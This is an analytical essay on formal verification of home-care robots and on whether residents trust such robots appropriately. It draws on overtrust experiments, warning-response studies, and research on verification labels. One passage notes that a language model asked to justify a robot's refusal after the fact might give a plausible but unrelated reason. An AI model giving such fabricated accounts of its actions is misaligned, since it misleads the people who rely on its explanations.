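Articles 8 and 10 of the Machinery Regulation, which set out manufacturers' main duties, do not mention formal verification. Manufacturers still have good reasons to use it. Testers may never stage the events that expose a faulty combination of rules, and trials take a long time to show that serious accidents are rare. A model check of a rule-based decision layer may take seconds, so the manufacturer can repeat it after every update. An assessor can also repeat it more easily than a company's own trials.

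The case against a general requirement is also strong. Decisions are one of 14 groups of hazards in ISO's draft, and money spent on proofs cannot go to better grippers or batteries. Few manufacturers or assessors have staff who can tell a meaningful formula from a vacuous one. A company could meet the requirement by proving something trivial about a model that leaves out the difficult parts, and customers might then take "formally verified" to mean the robot is safe. Verifiers also cannot handle the large networks that control the newest home robots, so requiring proofs about the whole robot would keep those machines off the market, including any that had performed well in thousands of trials.

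These objections are much weaker against a requirement that covers only small, readable components that guard against serious harm, such as the rules for calling an ambulance or the shield that controls what the robot may do near a lit stove. Engineers can already verify components of this size. The manufacturer should have to publish the properties checked and the assumptions about the resident along with the verdict, and give the assessor the model, so that someone outside the company can look for omissions such as the cup missing from the tray.

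## Whether verification leads people to trust a robot rightly

An assessor can examine a published list of properties and assumptions, but most residents will only hear that somebody has verified their robot. Dixon and colleagues, who worked on the Care-O-bot, wrote that model checking, alongside experiments with the real robot, "helps convince users of its trustworthiness". A model checker can't test that claim, because it is about people. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to reassure the users of autonomous systems, found that only a few verification researchers had considered how to communicate their results. Most of the work it covered relied on what designers thought users needed to know.

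Convincing people is not always desirable either, because a resident may take "verified" to cover more than anyone has proved.

### Trust that matches the robot

Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), researchers have studied calibration since the 1980s, originally to improve how operators work with automatic machinery. People who trust a system too much tend to misuse it, and people who trust it too little tend not to use it.

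Trusting a robot too little or too much can be dangerous at home. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of someone who doubts the robot and so doesn't take her medicine when it reminds her. Someone who trusts it too much may overlook a failed sensor and ask it to carry a hot drink. A person with dementia might take an overdose if a faulty robot kept repeating the same reminder.

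To calibrate her trust in a robot, a resident needs to know when it is likely to be wrong, as well as how often. If nine in ten of its warnings are correct and she acts on all of them, she responds correctly 90% of the time. If she instead acts on a random 90% of them, she responds correctly only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). To do better than 90%, she needs to know which warnings are likely to be wrong, for example because a heavy shopping bag on the sofa can register as a person. She could learn this sort of thing from the assumptions behind a proof, but not from being told only that the robot is "verified".

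The consequences of each mistake matter too. Looking at the stove takes a few seconds, so she should respond to every smoke warning even if half of them are false. She should be much more careful about a request whose effects she can't undo.

### Following a robot that makes mistakes

The Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project included an experiment on this problem. For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people aged 19 to 60 to the Robot House, one at a time, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, so each participant dealt with the friend's robot. The robot worked properly for some participants, but for the others it carried out a different option from the one they had selected and sometimes drove the wrong way.

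The robot then made four odd requests. It asked the participant to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password the robot supplied. Participants rated the faulty robot as significantly less trustworthy but were about as willing to do what it asked.

University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants complied. That figure is almost certainly the share of requests, because 143 of the 160 requests is 89.4% and no whole number of the 40 participants gives that percentage. Of the 17 refusals, 13 were of the request to pour orange juice, which the other 27 participants carried out. Salem and colleagues found that compliance depended on whether a participant could reverse the effect of a request, and juice can't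 be removed from soil the way letters can be taken back out of a bin. The participants were therefore at least somewhat critical, although most still poured the juice.

It is also unclear how much of this was trust. In their written explanations, 26 of the 40 said in effect that they had simply followed instructions, and 8 mentioned being in an experiment. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that people expect a university study to be safe, and that an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one that wasn't.

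A Georgia Tech team led by Paul Robinette made the situation feel more dangerous. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot led each volunteer to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot and sometimes made it enter the wrong room and circle twice, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. The robot pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteer had entered through.

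All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is about 87% to 100%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Following the robot was arguably reasonable, since it was brightly lit and carried the words "Emergency Guide Robot". People's behavior in some smaller follow-up tests is harder to justify. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people still didn't leave the way they had come.

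The researchers concluded, in a passage quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". No proof can make a robot work perfectly, but a model checker can test a requirement about warnings:

G ((*known fault* ∧ *gives advice*) → *warns of fault*)

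This requires a warning with every piece of advice, because an earlier warning may not be enough. At Georgia Tech, an experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and people still followed it when the alarm sounded. People questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. The formula covers only faults the robot can detect.

Both experiments are about ten years old and involved people who had just met the robot. They show that people can recognise that a robot is unreliable and still follow its instructions. Questionnaires alone are therefore a poor way to find out whether a proof has improved people's trust.

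### Ignoring a robot that is right

A verified alarm protects a resident only if she responds to it. The University of Hertfordshire's *Social credibility and safety of assistive home companions* sets out the hypothesis that a robot with poor manners is less safe. People who find the robot irritating may ignore its alerts or switch it off.

In *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions*, Menon describes a preliminary test of this idea with 30 people in the Robot House. Participants solved Sudoku puzzles while a robot interrupted them with warnings. For half of them, the robot spoke politely, kept a suitable distance and approached from the front. For the rest, it spoke abruptly, passed too close and came up from behind.

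| Warning | Responded to the polite robot | Responded to the rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| The oven is on | 79% | 50% |
| Some power sockets are still on (second warning) | 71% | 31% |
| Another robot is overheating | 79% | 56% |

The hazards were the same for both groups. People with the rude robot also took longer to deal with a hazard, and 15% to 20% of them just looked at it. Menon describes these results as trends. The reported group sizes are 15 each, but the percentages fit groups of 14 and 16. With groups of 14 and 16, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for the sockets in about one experiment in 15.

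If the oven figures are roughly right, a robot's politeness could matter more than a proof that it never misses an alarm. Suppose a polite robot gives 95% of the alarms it should, and people respond to 79% of them. People would then respond to about 75% of hazards. With a rude robot that had such a proof, they would respond to only 50%.

Formal requirements can make a robot annoying. If Winikoff's rule about drinks kept waking a resident at night, she might switch the robot off and lose its smoke warnings too. Engineers should therefore also set limits on interruptions and check them together with the reminder rules.

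However, making a robot polite does not bring people's trust in line with its reliability. The Hertfordshire researchers found that people with the polite robot were more likely to accept its assessment even when it contradicted their own experience. Those with the rude robot went to check whether it was right, which is the better response to a false alarm. A polite robot that also showed a picture of the oven would make it easy for people to respond and to check.

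### Trust over months at home

Salem and colleagues asked in 2015 what would happen if a robot worked correctly for two years and then made one serious mistake. Newer research suggests that this depends on the person's history with technology. *Towards Designing for (Dis)Trust in Technologies for Aging* (2026), a review of studies with older adults, describes a man who began to regain trust after a breakdown only once a new phone had worked reliably for some time. Participants in another study suspected that other older people trusted online banking partly because "they haven't been scammed yet".

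A resident might trust a robot with hot tea for a similar reason. If it serves her tea every day for a year without a spill, that is good evidence that spills are uncommon, but the spill rate could still be about 0.8%, or three a year. She has reason to trust the robot more than she did on the first day, but she should still watch the cup.

Long studies in real homes are rare and very small. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90, with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis, each had a small talking robot at home for 18 months. They found it easy to use, and four wanted to keep it. These results are encouraging about acceptance but provide little evidence of whether the women trusted the robot appropriately, because a resident can enjoy a robot's company and still believe everything it tells her. Other research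 involves much shorter contact. For the American part of *Living with a robot at home*, researchers demonstrated a delivery robot to 33 people and asked how they might use it.

Researchers have begun to measure trust by asking people to predict what a robot will do. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online video experiment in which participants predicted whether a robot would succeed in picking up and placing an object. The experiment tested how slips and freezes affected their expectations. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study, with no results published yet, in which carers of older adults will teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a house at Georgia Tech. The researchers will measure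 the absolute difference between each carer's estimate of the robot's performance and its actual performance, which shows the size of a mistake but not its direction. A carer who expects nine successes in ten and gets six would score the same as one who expects six and gets nine, although only the first trusts the robot too much.

### Does hearing about a proof change anyone's trust?

Direct experiments on this question are scarce, and none of the studies discussed here tested it with a home robot. Koay and colleagues' study of the Behaviour Checker measured usability and understanding, not trust. The closest experiment concerns money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group had a human adviser. The other three had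 the same AI adviser with different descriptions:

| | No information about quality | Certified | Mathematically verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

Verification did not raise trust. The 95% interval for its effect, calculated from the published averages, runs from about −0.3 to +0.1 points, which rules out all but a tiny increase. People felt they understood the verified adviser better than the one without any quality information, a statistically significant difference. This is slightly worrying because the study materials did not explain formal verification at any length. If the label makes people feel more informed than they are, they could be less likely to ask what the proof covers.

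The median investment was €15,000 higher with the verified adviser than with the other two. Tausch and colleagues suggest that a label might affect behaviour without affecting the trust people report. But the differences in investment were not statistically significant, and the averages for the verified adviser and the one without information differed by only about €4,300. Many participants chose round sums, so the median could move a long way if a few of them had chosen differently.

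The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year for five years and the rest that it had lost 3% a year, naming the market as one of the reasons. Participants rated the successful adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7 and the unsuccessful one's at 3.4, so a result that was partly due to luck affected their ratings far more than a proof did.

The money in the experiment was imaginary, so participants had nothing to lose. They also read that there were formal guarantees that the verified adviser worked correctly. This description was too broad, because the researchers' example of a provable property is only that the adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious client. If trust had risen, part of the increase would have been unjustified. Tausch and colleagues plan a new study with real incentives and a longer explanation.

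Research on quality labels for AI gives mixed results. In *In seal we trust?*, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants understood verification seals the least but wanted verification the most. But *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports that certification labels made people more willing to adopt AI systems by raising their trust. This effect may not last, according to *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of an experiment with 644 people. Certification raised trust before people used a system, but afterwards the system's performance mattered most. Poor performance also disappointed people more when the system was certified.

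People may respond better when they can connect a proof to something they already understand. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that checks students' mathematical proofs. When students doubted a proof that the tool had marked as verified, their confidence rose only after they had checked that each step in the tool's version matched what they had meant. Residents can't read a model of a robot, but they can judge whether "the robot tells you if the fridge is open" is what they wanted. A few students' comments are weak evidence about home robots, but they suggest that engineers should show people the individual requirements and not just the overall result.

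### Telling residents what a check found

A general warning to be careful would probably not help. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments in which people classified images with help from an AI system that gradually got worse. Asking them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to reduce it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing overtrust by telling people the specific conditions under which a robot may fail, and reducing undertrust by showing them what it can do.

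A counterexample already contains such conditions, but not in a form that most residents could read. An engineer, or a program with prepared sentences, could turn the failed check of the fridge alert into a short story:

*You leave the fridge open. Before the robot can tell you, the doorbell rings, and the robot deals with your visitor first. If more people come to the door, you may not hear about the fridge for a long time.*

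The story leaves out everything that doesn't affect the outcome. It also replaces the endless ringing in the formal counterexample, which a resident would rightly find absurd, with a busy afternoon. That substitution makes the story more useful but changes the claim, so the engineer should check that the shorter run can occur in the model.

A story covers one failure. For daily use, a household also needs to know what it can rely on, and a short list of promises with their conditions would provide this. The Care-O-bot's list might include the following:

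| Advice to the household | Basis |
|---|---|
| Once the robot starts a fridge alert, it will finish it unless something blocks its way. | NuSMV proved that no other behaviour interrupts the alert, but the model contains no obstacles. |
| If you send the robot to the sofa while the fridge is open, it may drop your order. Ask again. | The rules show that the fridge alert deletes the order. |
| Do not rely on the robot for the five o'clock tablet. | In the printed rules, the scheduler can never pick this reminder. |

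With such a list, a resident can trust the robot with one job and not another. A single mark for the whole robot is a poor summary, because the same check supports the first line of the list but not the third. The list would have to change whenever somebody taught the robot a new behaviour. Relatives and carers may be its main readers, especially if the resident has dementia. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), care staff and therapists wanted to be able to step in when necessary, and they could use the list to see when that might be.

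The robot can also explain why when it refuses an order. If a shield stops it from leaving the kitchen, it could say, "I'm staying because the stove is on and I can't see anyone else here." A resident standing behind the door would then know that the robot had failed to detect her and could correct the error, which she couldn't do if it said only, "I can't do that for safety reasons."

The explanation should come from the rule that blocked the order. A language model asked afterwards to justify the refusal might give a plausible but unrelated reason. Even a true explanation can persuade people too easily, as the orange juice case suggests, so the robot should also invite the resident to check the stove. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends announcing changes with both light and speech, for people who see or hear poorly,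 and offering to contact a person when the robot can't recover from a problem.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI* also proposes first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it alone. Counterexamples would make good scripts for these sessions. For example, an engineer could leave the fridge open, ring the doorbell and let the resident watch the robot deal with the door before the fridge. But a demonstration may not change what people do under pressure. In Georgia Tech's main experiment, half of the volunteers had watched their robot navigate badly, and they still followed it when the alarm sounded minutes later.

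Researchers could test these methods by adapting the design of *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). Its participants judged eight answers from an AI system, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Anyone who believed all the answers, or none of them, would score four. In a home version, a robot could give eight warnings, half of them mistaken in ways predictable from the list of conditions. One group would hear only that engineers had verified the robot, another would receive the list, and a third would hear nothing about verification. If people's decisions were independent, about 32 participants in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from four correct decisions to five. The researchers should repeat the test after participants have lived with the robot for six months, when they may have forgotten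 the list.
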